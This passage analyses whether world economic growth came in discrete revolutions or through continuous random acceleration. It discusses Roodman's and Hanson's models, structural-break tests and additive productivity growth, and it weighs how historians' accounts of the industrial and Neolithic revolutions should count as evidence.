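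Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) combines Kremer's feedback between population and ideas with changes in the share of output that goes to inventors, which depends on institutions such as property rights. In Jones's simulations, the rise in that share was arguably the most important single factor in the move to modern growth. The feedback is continuous, but the model does not explain why inventors' share rose, and the share could have changed quickly or slowly. Garfinkel cites Jones's work as a combination of the two views, so they should not be treated as the only options.

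Garfinkel's main objection to explanations of this kind is that they treat every period alike. In what he admits is an unfair extension of the population theory, he imagines a world with the technology of 10,000 BCE but as many people as in 2020, perhaps because the planet is larger. If earlier inventions are even slightly easier to make than later ones, the theory implies that these billions of foragers should soon start innovating much faster than we do, which is hard to believe. But as Garfinkel later acknowledged, in Kremer's preferred version a higher level of technology also speeds up invention, so today's growth does not depend on population alone. The combinatorial model avoids the problem more completely, because a world with few tools has few combinations to try, however many people live in it.

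### Steady gains and S-curves in single industries

Theories of economy-wide growth rest on assumptions about how the economy's parts improve, so it matters whether single industries improve steadily or in S-curves. Christiano expected steady gains because people learn by doing, talk to one another and improve what they inherited. His critic had instead seen people at work "flop around" until something worked, improve quickly and then get stuck.

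Part of the disagreement came from measuring different things. Christiano pointed out that the adoption of a technology has to follow an S-curve, since it must level off once everyone has the technology, but productivity has no such limit. The critic replied that falling costs in one industry often come from cheaper inputs made in another. To see the true shape of an industry's productivity growth, we would have to hold its inputs constant, which is difficult with the available data.

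Anton Howes, an economic historian who studies the causes of accelerating invention, argued that the whole economy need not follow an S-curve even if every industry does. Every source of growth is finite. The first farms to replace the plough with a tractor gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has one. Tariffs can't fall below zero, and conquerors run out of land. What looks like an exponential curve is made up of many such limited gains, one after another. Suppose each one eventually adds 5% to output. If a new one comes every 50 years, the economy grows by about 0.1% a year, and if one comes every two and a half years, it grows by about 2%. So how often gains arrive matters much more than the shape of each one, and the question is whether inventions began to arrive more often gradually or all at once.

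The critic replied that if S-curves differ enormously in size, a handful may account for most of the change, and the total will then look like a few large steps however many small ones there are. This is a real possibility, but the discussion did not establish that inventions differ that much in size. AI Impacts' survey of individual technologies is weak evidence against it, since large, clear jumps made up only a small part of the progress in an average trend.

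Howes also noted that the effect of an invention depends on the size of the sector it improves. Doubling productivity in a sector with 5% of output adds about 5% to the total, compared with 40% for a sector with 40% of output. Even a major advance in manufacturing in 1300 might barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. A sector can therefore improve at a steady pace for centuries and seem to cause a revolution when it becomes large. Christiano guessed that any discontinuities in later history arose in much this way.

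### Is there a compact theory of revolutions?

Roodman wrote that he had seen "no parsimonious theory for episodic models". He meant a theory made of one or a few differential equations, in which the economy's current state determines how it changes next and growth comes in distinct episodes. Hanson's formula does not qualify because it makes growth depend only on the date.

Some theories do produce jumps in growth, if we allow equations that move in steps of a generation. Hansen and Prescott have one for the Industrial Revolution, as do Galor and Weil, whose paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* twenty years before Roodman's comment. Chu and Xu have since modeled both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Garfinkel's addendum mentions others, including models in which weak property rights limit the reward for investing and innovating. He claimed only that it is "not too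 hard" to build a model with a phase transition, not that any of these models was true.

That ease counts both for and against them. Models with two or more technologies produce one revolution for each new way of producing that the economist includes, and no others. Chu and Xu get two revolutions because they include foraging, farming and industry. Their equations contain eleven constants, though two or three of these only set the units, while Roodman's model has four. Their equations also leave out chance, so they give no likelihood to compare with his. Roodman was asking for a process that produces revolutions at random as the economy grows, which these models don't provide. The closest proposal is still Hanson's suggestion that people in a larger economy make more attempts to find the next growth mode, but nobody in this exchange has turned it into equations.

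## Can continuous random growth look like a series of revolutions?

Growth can seem to fall into eras even when the process behind it never changes, because chance makes some periods much faster than others. In Roodman's model, the expected growth rate rises with each doubling of world product, but the random shocks are so large that actual growth over one doubling time is usually between half and one and a half times the expected rate. A rough calculation that holds the expected rate fixed within each doubling time implies that growth slows from one doubling time to the next about a quarter of the time and at least doubles about three times in ten. A history of fifteen doublings would then contain about three slowdowns and about four accelerations large enough that historians might name them.

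Even without randomness, a smooth hyperbola can look like two eras with a takeoff between them. Nielsen (2016), in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth*, calls the takeoff an illusion and recommends plotting one divided by the population. If the growth rate is strictly proportional to size, this turns the hyperbola into a straight falling line, and a real change in the process would appear as a bend. Nielsen saw no such bend and concluded that the industrial revolution had no effect on population growth. That conclusion goes too far, because the plot compresses recent history so much that a bend in the last two centuries would be easy to miss. With population in billions, a rise from 0.5 to 1 lowers the line by 1, while a rise from 4 to 8 lowers it by only 0.125.

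The choice of graph matters for world product too. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey plotted human population with logarithmic scales on both axes and drew three rising waves for toolmaking, farming and industry. Roodman plotted world product on the same scales, drew a straight line through it, and described the two later revolutions as "gentle undulations". People can reasonably disagree about whether the waves in such a graph are a real pattern or just noise.

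### Simulated histories

In a 2022 exchange with Erdil, Christiano predicted that ten histories simulated with Roodman's model would resemble sums of exponentials about as closely as actual history does. If he is right, the good fit of Hanson's formula is no evidence for separate growth modes.

In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano wrote that he had spent some time fitting curves to various random growth models. He found that two unrelated curves spliced together often fitted well, even though he knew that the underlying process was continuous. This evidence is informal, and he gave no numbers, such as how many simulations he ran or how well the curves fitted. Erdil agreed that the experiment was worth doing and said he would try it, but their exchange ended without results from either of them.

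A proper version of this test would not be hard to run. Someone could simulate a thousand histories from Roodman's model, sample each at the dates in the real record, fit Hanson's formula to all of them, and check whether it fits the real record unusually well. The result is not obvious, because Roodman's model produces frequent slowdowns and Hanson's formula cannot. The formula is a sum of exponentials, so its faster-growing terms make up a growing share of the total and its growth rate never falls. Simulated histories with long slowdowns would therefore fit it badly, but the real record also fits it badly in places.

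Roodman's own percentile test gives reason for caution, since growth stayed high for longer in the nineteenth century than his model predicts. Christiano accepted that the model's errors are correlated over time. He attributed this to slowly changing influences, such as institutional quality, and thought Hanson's formula avoids the problem mainly because its eight parameters make it flexible enough to fit the data. He may be right, but adding slowly changing shocks produces a different model, and his prediction would need to be tested again in that model.

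### Random walks and broken trends

Economists have spent decades on a similar problem, whether shocks to national output last or fade. In a random walk, each year's output equals last year's plus average growth plus a shock, and the shock's effect is permanent. If output instead fluctuates around a fixed trend, the effect fades. The random walk corresponds loosely to Roodman's equation, where a plague alters the whole later path. A trend that changes only at a few rare breaks is closer to Hanson's picture, where only new growth modes, not ordinary shocks, have lasting effects.

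In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long American time series, including output and employment, and concluded that nearly all of them behaved like random walks. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) showed that a single break in a series could produce the same test result.

Suppose output grows along a steady 3% trend, drops by 30% in one crash, and then grows at 3% again from the lower level. An economist who doesn't know about the crash fits one straight line to the logarithm of output. The data lie above that line for decades before the crash and below it for decades afterwards. Such long departures look like the effects of permanent shocks, so the standard test can't rule out a random walk. Perron proved that no amount of data would solve this problem.

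He then built tests that allow for one break. He placed it at the 1929 crash, as a sudden fall in the level of output. For a separate series of postwar quarterly output, he placed it at the 1973 oil shock, as a change in slope. With these dates fixed, he could reject the random walk for 11 of the 14 series and for the quarterly one. On his reading, the crash and the oil shock were the only shocks with lasting effects. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, note that, if he is right, some earlier studies had exaggerated how long the effects of ordinary shocks last.

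Perron's conclusion required treating 1929 and 1973 as events from outside the ordinary process. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron knew where the breaks were because he had seen the data. They let the test search for the date and adjusted the standard of proof accordingly. The evidence against a random walk became weaker than Perron had found for many of the series, but stronger for several others, including industrial production and real output. When economists later allowed for two breaks at unknown dates, they found more evidence against random walks than Zivot and Andrews had, but less than Perron.

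The adjustment is necessary because searching over many dates gives more chances to find a break by luck. If a test at one date chosen in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time, testing 20 dates would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time if the results were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 5%. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains that the test statistic in a search is the largest one over all possible dates, so it has to exceed a higher threshold. The same applies to a break in world growth around 1800, to the extent that people chose the date because growth sped up then.

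### Breaks that are not there

Adjusting for the search doesn't remove every false positive. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that break tests can have the wrong error rates when a series or its errors depend strongly on their own past values. The tests can also mislead when the size of the errors changes at the same time as the suspected break. Both problems are likely in the growth record, where slumps and booms can last for centuries and the figures become far more accurate towards the present.

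*Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (2024) tested several methods on simulated series in which a parameter drifted continuously and also jumped twice. In one set of 2,000 series with 100 observations each, a common step-by-step method found too many breaks 26% of the time and none 13% of the time. Longer series made the true breaks easier to find, but also made the method more likely to count too many. More data alone may therefore not settle the dispute, because if growth really drifts, a test for jumps will still tend to detect some.

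Real breaks can also be hard to date. *Estimating breakpoints between climate states in the Cenozoic Era* (2024) simulated a random walk whose average step doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, with typical shocks of about 1. On average, the estimated date of the change was too late. A tenfold rise in the average step was much easier to date. Roodman's model predicts growth of 0.4% a year for 1700. A doubling of that rate would have been small compared with the yearly shocks, like the simulated doubling, while a rise to 2% would have been closer to the tenfold rise.

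Most break tests also exclude dates near the start and end of a record, since too few observations lie on one side of them. A test of world product since 10,000 BCE that leaves out 15% of the years at each end can't detect a break after about the year 200, so it misses the industrial revolution. If it leaves out 15% of the data points at each end instead, it can detect an industrial break but not one in the first few thousand years of farming.

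### How one jump can look like continuous acceleration

It is just as easy to mistake a revolution for continuous acceleration, which is why Garfinkel wanted to estimate the exponent from data before industrialisation. His example is an economy that doesn't grow before 1700 and grows at a steady 2% a year afterwards. A regression of its growth rate on its size gives an exponent "significantly greater than zero".

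We can check this with one observation per century from the year 0 to 2000. The economy starts at size 1, and we fit a and b by regression so that a × size^b is as close as possible to actual growth.

| Period | Size at start of century | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1700 | 1 | 0% | 0.22% |
| 1700 to 1800 | 1 | 2% | 0.22% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 7.2 | 2% | 0.70% |
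| 1900 to 2000 | 52 | 2% | 2.2% |

The best-fitting b is about 0.58, and the usual test rejects a value of zero at the 1% level. This is very close to Roodman's 0.55 for the real world, although growth in the invented economy accelerated only once. The closeness is partly luck, because b comes out at about 0.9, nearer to Kremer's figure, if the flat period starts in 10,000 BCE. Roodman also used a different method on different data, so the example doesn't show that his estimate is an artefact. But it shows that an exponent of this size isn't enough on its own to determine whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped.

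In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that the example leaves out half of the statistical work. A regression assumes that its errors are independent, and Kremer had checked whether his were. The errors in the table clearly aren't. The curve is slightly too high for seventeen centuries, far too low for two, and then slightly too high again, so someone who checked the errors would notice that the equation was wrong.

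This is a good defence of testing, but it gives only limited support to the continuous hypothesis. The runs of high and then low values in Roodman's test look much like the last three rows, and either a single jump or long-lasting shocks could have produced them. To separate these explanations, we would have to model both and compare how well they predict.

### Comparing models by their forecasts

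*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. It compares exponential growth, which economists usually assume, with additive growth, in which productivity rises by about the same amount each year. (The first author is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who modelled the industrial revolution.)

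Suppose productivity starts at 1 and rises by 0.025 in the first year. If growth is additive, productivity rises by 0.025 every year and reaches 2 after 40 years, when annual growth has fallen from 2.5% to 1.25%. If growth is exponential, productivity keeps growing by 2.5% a year and reaches about 2.7 after 40 years. American productivity since 1947 has roughly followed the additive path.

Both of Jones and colleagues' models include chance. Yearly shocks change productivity directly, and the trend also drifts at random. The trend is the yearly increment in one model and the percentage growth rate in the other. For each year from 1890, the researchers estimated the current trend from the data up to that point and used each model to produce a probability distribution for productivity ten years later. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome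 and added up the scores over time. The difference between the two totals is the log Bayes factor, which they used to update the odds between the models.

The initial probabilities were 90% for exponential growth and 10% for additive growth. The probability of additive growth stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100% and stayed there except for a dip in the 2000s. The additive model's ten-year forecasts also had less than half the mean squared error of the exponential model's. The additive model forecast better in 22 of 23 countries.

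A difference of 3 in the scores would normally mean odds of about 20 to 1, but noisy data can easily produce one by chance. Jones and colleagues therefore counted only a quarter of each difference, which reduces those odds to about 2 to 1. The discount is also useful because ten-year forecasts made every year overlap, so one surprising decade affects about ten scores. The additive model came out ahead with five-year and fifteen-year forecasts too, and when the researchers re-estimated the size of the shocks each year from past data alone.

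The evidence took so long to build up partly because of a break around 1930. With productivity in 1890 set to 1, the yearly increment was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Both models missed this jump and forecast too little productivity for the 1950s. The jump also made an additive path look curved, as in Garfinkel's example. The economist Robert Solow had noticed a possible break when he studied the years 1909 to 1949, but his data alone barely change the probabilities of the two models. The test does not yet strongly favour either model for China, where productivity took off around 1980 and sped up again between 2000 and 2010.

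To see whether the break was driving their result, Jones and colleagues replaced the drifting trends with three constant-trend regimes, each at least 20 years long, and estimated the dates from the data. The additive model still did better, even when they allowed it only one break and the exponential model two. The additive model had one clear break, in the 1930s, and little evidence for a second. In the exponential model, the trend had to rise around the 1940s and then fall by the 1960s. That fall is the well-known productivity slowdown, which counts as a break only if we expected exponential growth.

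However, the study didn't score the version with breaks against the version with drift. Both show the increment rising sharply between the 1930s and 1950, the first in a step and the second over a number of years. So even with 128 yearly figures for American productivity, the study doesn't show whether the change was a jump or a fast stretch of a continuous process.

Philippon's earlier paper *Additive Growth* (2022) applied the idea to a much longer period. As Jones and colleagues summarise it, productivity at the technological frontier grew roughly in a straight line from 1650 to 1830, in a steeper line from 1830 to 1930, and in a still steeper one since. This gives the jump hypothesis some support that doesn't rely on the population guesses. It also resembles the story in which growth fades within each era until the next breakthrough, because adding the same amount each year means a falling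 percentage rate. But the pattern has three accelerations in under four centuries, whereas the familiar account has a single industrial revolution. If jumps come that often, a continuous curve may describe the long run almost as well.

### What a test on world history would need

A comparison of forecasts for world product would need a jump model that includes chance. Erdil sketched one for Christiano with five parameters:

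- one for how many doublings an era typically lasts;
- two for how much faster each new era grows than the last, and how much that varies;
- one for the size of the random shocks within an era;
- one for how smoothly eras give way to each other.

Erdil's model has only one more parameter than Roodman's, though it would still incur a complexity penalty for leaving the length and speed of each era open. Christiano answered that he would then add one more parameter to the continuous model, to let shocks persist. Erdil worried that tuning this parameter to recent history would give misleading forecasts for the next 50 or 100 years.

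They also disagreed about how to test the models. Christiano suggested fitting each model once a century and using it to predict growth over the next hundred years. He guessed that Roodman's model would beat Hanson's on this test, despite its runs of errors. Erdil was unsure, and cared more about the narrower question of how likely world product is, when it has just doubled in a certain number of years, to grow more than eightfold in the same number of years again. Without random shocks, Roodman's model never predicts this, since at his estimate the next three doublings take about one and a half times as long as the last one. A model with jumps might better predict when such growth will happen, even if it predicts ordinary centuries less well.

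Data quality would limit either test. Roodman used error ranges from a climate-modelling database, with uncertainty of 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1, 25% in 1700, 5% in 1900 and 1% in 2000. Suppose we want to tell constant growth from growth that accelerates with an exponent of 0.55, and we already know the starting rate. If growth starts at 2% a year and the figures are accurate to 1%, the two paths differ by twice the error after about 13 years. If growth starts at 0.05% a year and the figures are accurate only to 50%, reaching that threshold takes about 2,600 years. Random shocks would make both periods longer.

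When Roodman raised or lowered all the figures together according to their uncertainty, his exponent stayed between about 0.49 and 0.62. Errors that differ from one date to the next are a bigger problem when looking for breaks. If world product had doubled in the thousand years before the year 1 and again in the thousand years after it, growing at a steady 0.07% a year, an estimate for the year 1 that was a third too low would make growth seem to jump from 0.03% to 0.11%. An estimate a third too high would make growth seem to fall by more than half. Either error is well within the stated range.

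The record also contains less information than its length suggests. Hanson used 54 data points and Roodman's preferred series has 36, but many population estimates are copied or adjusted from earlier ones. For dates before 1500 where Roodman had a population estimate but no income estimate, he assumed that income per person moved in step with population, so those income figures add no evidence about when income changed.

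Above all, there are very few jumps from which to estimate a jump model. Erdil counted two cases where the answer to his question about eightfold growth was yes, one around each revolution. Christiano counted one at most, and thought that it depended on guesses about early populations. Anyone fitting Erdil's model would have to use those one or two cases to estimate how long eras last, how much growth speeds up between them, and how much both vary.

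## Should historians' accounts of revolutions count as evidence?

People who believe growth came in jumps have only one or two past jumps to learn from, so they rely heavily on historians, who have long described the start of farming and the rise of industry as revolutions. In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano calls the belief that these were discrete changes "growth folklore". He argues that Garfinkel can't "have it both ways" by rejecting the early population figures as guesswork while using another kind of folklore to draw attention to the jump hypothesis.

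Using folklore to suggest a hypothesis is different from using it as evidence. A doctor might test a herbal remedy because villagers swear by it, then judge it by the trial alone. Similarly, the jump hypothesis can still be considered even if the stories that first suggested it are poor. But Garfinkel also used the stories as evidence, writing that historians' narratives, the differences between modern and premodern economies, and the differences in growth between modern countries together count "for at least as much as the simplicity prior". Christiano is right to ask for the same standard on both sides when the stories are used this way.

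The same standard can still give different results for early population figures and historians' accounts, because the two kinds of folklore go wrong in different ways. The population figures may be too inaccurate to measure growth. Historians are unlikely to be badly wrong that English mills began spinning cotton with water and steam power in the late eighteenth century, but it is a weak step to infer from those mills that the process behind world growth went through a short, fundamental change.

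Garfinkel conceded the weaknesses of historians' evidence but replied that they use much more than estimates of world output. As far as he could tell, most prominent economic historians favour a phase change. He couldn't recall any who favoured the alternative, but said he wasn't widely read in the field.

### Where "industrial revolution" came from

In *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, Coleman (1989) traces the phrase "industrial revolution" to French writers of the 1820s and 1830s, who compared new spinning machines and steam engines with the political revolutions of 1789 and 1830. Most of them meant it as a figure of speech. In 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui applied it to England, and two years later the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne used it as a chapter title.

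Friedrich Engels turned the phrase "industrial revolution" into the name of a great historical event. After moving to Manchester in 1842 to work for his father's firm, he wrote in German in 1845 that the industrial revolution was as important for England as the political revolution had been for France. He thought it had created the working class that would carry out the next revolution. Hardly anyone in England used the phrase. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that opening up foreign trade sometimes works "a complete industrial revolution", but in later editions he toned this down to "a sort of industrial revolution".

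The phrase caught on in English after Arnold Toynbee, an Oxford economist and social reformer, lectured on the subject in 1881 and 1882. In the published version, *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England* (1884), Toynbee admitted that he had "no accurate materials" for the population in 1760, because there were no official figures before 1801. He knew more about particular trades. The cotton trade had tripled between 1788 and 1803, and iron production had nearly doubled in the eight years after 1788.

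He also gave rates of population growth for England, calculated from what he called imperfect materials.

| Period | Population growth per decade |
|---|---|
| Before 1751 | 3% at most |
| 1751 to 1781 | 6% |
| 1781 to 1791 | 9% |
| 1791 to 1801 | 11% |
| 1801 to 1811 | 14% |
| 1811 to 1821 | 18% |

Growth rises sixfold in about seventy years, but most of the rise does not happen in any single decade. The largest proportional increase, from 3% to 6%, comes before 1769, Toynbee's date for the earliest of the inventions he thought had transformed the cotton industry. These figures are consistent with both hypotheses.

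Growth rates were also a small part of what Toynbee meant by a revolution. He mainly described how factories replaced work at home, large farms replaced small ones, and wages became the only tie between masters and workers. Cunningham (1922), another early economic historian, dated the revolution to 1770–1840 in *The Industrial Revolution* but wrote that "we have no adequate means of gauging" how rapid it was.

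### A Neolithic revolution modelled on the industrial one

The term "Neolithic revolution" comes from the archaeologist Gordon Childe. In *Man Makes Himself*, Childe (1936) wanted to judge historical change by a standard that didn't depend on the historian's politics or religion, so he chose population. A change was a success if it helped people to survive and multiply, and a revolution would appear as an "upward kink in the population curve".

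His model was Britain. He gave its population as 5.8 million in 1670, 6.5 million in 1750, 16.3 million in 1801 and 27.5 million in 1851. On these figures, population growth jumped twelvefold, from 0.15% a year before 1750 to 1.8% a year in the next half-century.

Most of that jump is almost certainly a mistake. Childe's early figures look like estimates for England and Wales, while his figures for 1801 and 1851 match the United Kingdom, including Ireland. Toynbee put the population at only 9.2 million in 1803. With that figure, growth after 1750 is about 0.65% a year. This is still more than four times the earlier rate, but the kink is much less sharp than the one Childe drew.

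Childe then looked for similar kinks in prehistory, where he had no population curve. In a note on chronology, he warned that dates before 3000 BCE were "just guesses". Childe (1950) later cited the population densities of more recent societies with Neolithic technology, which reached 30 or more people per square mile on some Pacific islands but stayed below 2 in North America before Columbus. These densities help to show how many people the land can support once they farm it, but not how fast the population grew or whether its growth rate changed suddenly.

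The idea of revolutions also owed something to politics. *The Invention of Prehistory and the Rediscovery of Europe* (2019), a study of Childe's sources, attributes his scheme of revolutions to dialectical materialism, the Marxist theory that history advances through conflict. *The V. Gordon Childe Memorial Lecture*, which is openly partisan, links his use of the word "revolution" to his support for the Bolsheviks. This doesn't make him wrong about farming, but his politics, and not only the archaeological evidence, may have led him to divide the past this way.

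Childe modelled the Neolithic revolution on the industrial one, so the two names are not independent evidence that growth comes in jumps. He also listed a third revolution between them, the rise of cities, which the jump hypothesis usually leaves out. Coleman notes that other scholars went on to find "industrial revolutions" in many periods from the Bronze Age to the twentieth century. If we treat historians' use of the word "revolution" as evidence for jumps, we need a reason to count two of these revolutions and ignore the rest.

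### Names that gather many events into one

Historians often explain an event by showing that it belongs to a larger development. For example, they group paintings, translations and new styles of building under the name "Renaissance" because these are connected and easier to understand together. In the 1940s and 1950s the philosopher W. H. Walsh called this way of explaining events colligation, a word he borrowed from the Victorian philosopher of science William Whewell. Philosophers call a name like "Renaissance" a colligatory concept.

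Toynbee used the name "the Industrial Revolution" to cover spinning machines, canals, enclosed fields, higher rents and the hostility between masters and workers. How good such a name is depends on whether the events are connected and whether grouping them helps us understand them. But a historian can use it well without making a definite claim about growth rates, just as someone can speak of the Renaissance without claiming that the output of paintings suddenly started growing faster. Coleman came close to this view when he called the industrial revolution "a metaphor for a complexity not otherwise describable".

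We can test whether a historian is also making a claim about growth by asking what they would have to withdraw if perfect data showed smooth acceleration. Childe would have to withdraw his revolutions, because he defined them by kinks in a curve. Toynbee could keep nearly everything he wrote about factories and farms. Stearns (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution in World History*, could also keep his definition, since he ends the most revolutionary period when most workers use some powered equipment and work in an industrially organised way. He thinks a society takes seventy to a hundred years to reach that point.

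The opposite problem arises when people use growth to decide where to apply the name. Several archaeological studies that Garfinkel used link a surge in population to the start of "intensive agriculture" in the region. Christiano suspected that the researchers had dated that start to whenever growth sped up, since people had often farmed there earlier and he saw no obvious reason for choosing that date. Garfinkel wasn't sure whether this was true. If it is, the association between intensive agriculture and faster growth holds by definition and can't support the jump hypothesis.

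### Would people speak of revolutions anyway?

The mere fact that people call some period a revolution hardly changes the odds between the two hypotheses. People would almost certainly speak of revolutions if growth had come in jumps, but they would probably do so under continuous random growth too. By the rough calculation for Roodman's model given earlier, the growth rate at least doubles from one doubling time to the next about three times in ten. If these chances are independent, a history of fifteen doublings has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one such acceleration.

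What people said and when they said it could still matter. Belief in a revolution isn't only the result of hindsight, since people living at the time also noticed large changes. The Open University describes how public discussion in the 1780s focused on the new cotton-making machines and the steep rise in cotton exports. In 1835 the newspaper editor Edward Baines compared the effect of the textile inventions on manufacturing with the effect of printing on literature. But these observers were describing one industry, and a small sector can grow very quickly for decades before it much affects total output. Earlier writers, including Adam Smith, had described a longer and more gradual rise of manufacturing, but the excitement over cotton pushed that account aside.

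Historians also need to divide the past into manageable periods for books and courses, and teaching then spreads those divisions. By 1914, according to Coleman, more than half the tutorial classes of the Workers' Educational Association, a British adult education body, were studying economics and economic history. Many of the students learned some version of Toynbee's account. Thousands of former students could then speak of the Industrial Revolution without adding any evidence for it.

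Specialisation has a similar effect. A commenter under Garfinkel's essay had read several books on the "great divergence", the question of why north-western Europe became so much richer than China and other advanced societies. The books gave different causes and dates, but all of them treated the divergence as something special to explain. This is partly self-selection, because someone who saw industrialisation as the continuation of an old trend would have less reason to write such a book. The historian John Nef, who studied British industry between 1540 and 1640, found rapid technical progress and growing large-scale industry in that period, and traced the industrial revolution much further back than Toynbee had. The lecture on Childe attributes this to Nef's conservative dislike of revolutions, but historians may tend to find important changes in the period they know best.

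Some experts' opinions also overlap with the growth data. The economic historian Brad DeLong describes the long nineteenth century as a "rupture" in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He also built the world product series that Hanson used, including its fourfold allowance for new goods, which begins in 1800. DeLong knows far more about the period than the series contains, but anyone who counts both the series and his judgement as evidence for a break may be counting some of the same information twice.

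### Mokyr and Allen

Garfinkel's two main examples of historians who see a phase change are Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, and they explain it very differently.

Mokyr attributes sustained growth to a change in knowledge. For most of history, people found useful techniques by trial and error and didn't know why they worked. Brewers, for example, made beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. Such techniques are hard to improve or adapt, so progress tended to stall. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European scholars increasingly shared their experiments and measurements and tried to make them useful, and Britain had many skilled craftsmen who could turn ideas into working machines. Better explanations led to better techniques, which gave scientists new instruments and new problems, so growth could continue instead of fading as it had before.

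Allen's explanation, which Garfinkel used for his tipping point, is based on high British wages and cheap coal. On Allen's figures, the spinning jenny was very profitable in England, barely profitable in France and unprofitable in India, where labour was much cheaper. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were worth using mainly near coal mines. People elsewhere might have been just as inventive, but they had less reason to develop these machines. British engineers later improved the machines until they were profitable in countries with lower wages and more expensive fuel.

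Mokyr thinks the decisive change was in what educated people knew and how they shared it, while Allen thinks that similar inventors in a country with cheap labour and expensive fuel would have made different choices. Both believe there was a break in growth, and their disagreement about its cause doesn't refute it. But their belief in the break depends partly on growth figures that are in dispute.

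Allen and Mokyr's agreement is only partly independent. They didn't take their explanations from each other, and Allen emphasises wages and fuel prices while Mokyr emphasises the ideas and habits of scientists and inventors. But both set out to explain the same British episode, which historians had regarded as a turning point long before either of them was born. Howe, in *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, finds that economists between 1890 and 1914 also agreed on the event but disputed its cause. Historical economists credited protectionist trade policy for Britain's early industrialisation, while most other economists thought that it began only after Britain had abolished such policies. This pattern has lasted for more than a century, which suggests that belief in the event came before any particular explanation.

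Agreement among historians is stronger evidence when they reached their judgements independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a historian has a 90% chance of describing industrialisation as a fundamental break if the jump hypothesis is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. One such judgement favours jumps by 90/60, or 1.5 to 1. Ten independent judgements would favour them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If all ten historians learned the same account from the same sources, their agreement favours jumps by little more than 1.5 to 1. If it is equivalent to two independent judgements, it favours them by 2.25 to 1.

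The same applies to the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Half went to Mokyr for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires, and the other half to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their theory of how new products and methods drive growth by replacing old ones. The prize committee said the last two centuries were the first time the world had seen sustained growth. Before that, it said, important inventions sometimes raised incomes, but growth always levelled off. This comes close to Garfinkel's picture of surges that fade until some barrier falls. But the committee was honouring Mokyr's work, so its statement can't count as separate confirmation of his view.

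It is also mainly about living standards, while the dispute between jumps and continuous acceleration is mainly about total output. In Kremer's model, incomes stay flat for millennia and then rise without any change in the process that produces ideas. Someone who believes in continuous acceleration can therefore accept nearly everything the committee said about incomes, including that the last two centuries were unprecedented.

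### Historians who doubted the revolution

Mokyr wrote in 1985 that "historians of all persuasions" saw the industrial revolution as a new departure comparable to the beginning of monotheism or language. Coleman pointed out that some of the most influential recent work contradicted this. Historians who used economic statistics had found slow growth before 1830 and stressed continuity with earlier centuries. Michael Fores had even argued in 1981 that a British industrial revolution never happened, though the historian A. E. Musson soon published a firm rebuttal.

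Others objected mainly to the name "Industrial Revolution". Rondo Cameron called it a misnomer in the title of a 1982 article, which Katigbak cites in *The mythic and etymological origins of "The Industrial Revolution"* when asking why the phrase has lasted so well. T. S. Ashton, who wrote a standard short history of the period, distrusted the phrase but kept it because it had become too common to replace. As his example shows, historians who use the name don't necessarily believe in a sudden change, which makes it harder to count how many do.

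Coleman is hard to place on either side. He thought the phrase had become a myth, by which he meant a story that expresses what a society believes, whether or not it is true. Socialists used the myth to portray capitalism as a catastrophe for workers, and from the 1970s conservatives used it to celebrate free enterprise. But Coleman didn't think the changes themselves were imaginary. He also criticised the statistical historians for ignoring what people at the time believed they were seeing, and he wanted researchers to study much longer periods, such as 1450 to 1850, rather than treat industrialisation in isolation.

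In the early 1990s Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson defended the older view that there had been radical change and a real discontinuity. They argued that national totals obscured rapid change in some regions and industries by averaging it with slower change elsewhere. The totals also revealed little about new ways of organising work, or about the women and children who did so much of it. Their argument is a good reason not to infer from slow national growth that little was happening. It is less useful for showing that the trend in total output changed suddenly, since the change they describe is largely missing from the totals.

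### What totals leave out

Historians' accounts are most useful as evidence of how people produced things. Total output can't show whether an extra unit came from a new rice field or a new machine. Garfinkel, recalling a history of the Chinese economy from memory, wrote that much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from planting early-ripening rice and, later, American crops, and from turning marshes and hillsides into farmland. Wider markets and changes in property rights also helped people use resources better. New machines mattered much less. In industrial economies, growth depends heavily on science, machinery and fossil fuels. This difference supports the claim that the causes of growth changed, without relying on accurate population figures.

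Garfinkel also argued that continuous growth fits badly with how local the industrial revolution was. A very large share of the important inventions came from Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. This is a problem for a simple theory in which more people produce more inventions, but less so for continuous acceleration in general, because faster growth has to start somewhere, and Roodman's model treats the world as a single economy and does not predict where. Christiano added that Europe's technology was already unprecedented by 1700, so its later lead may not need a separate explanation.

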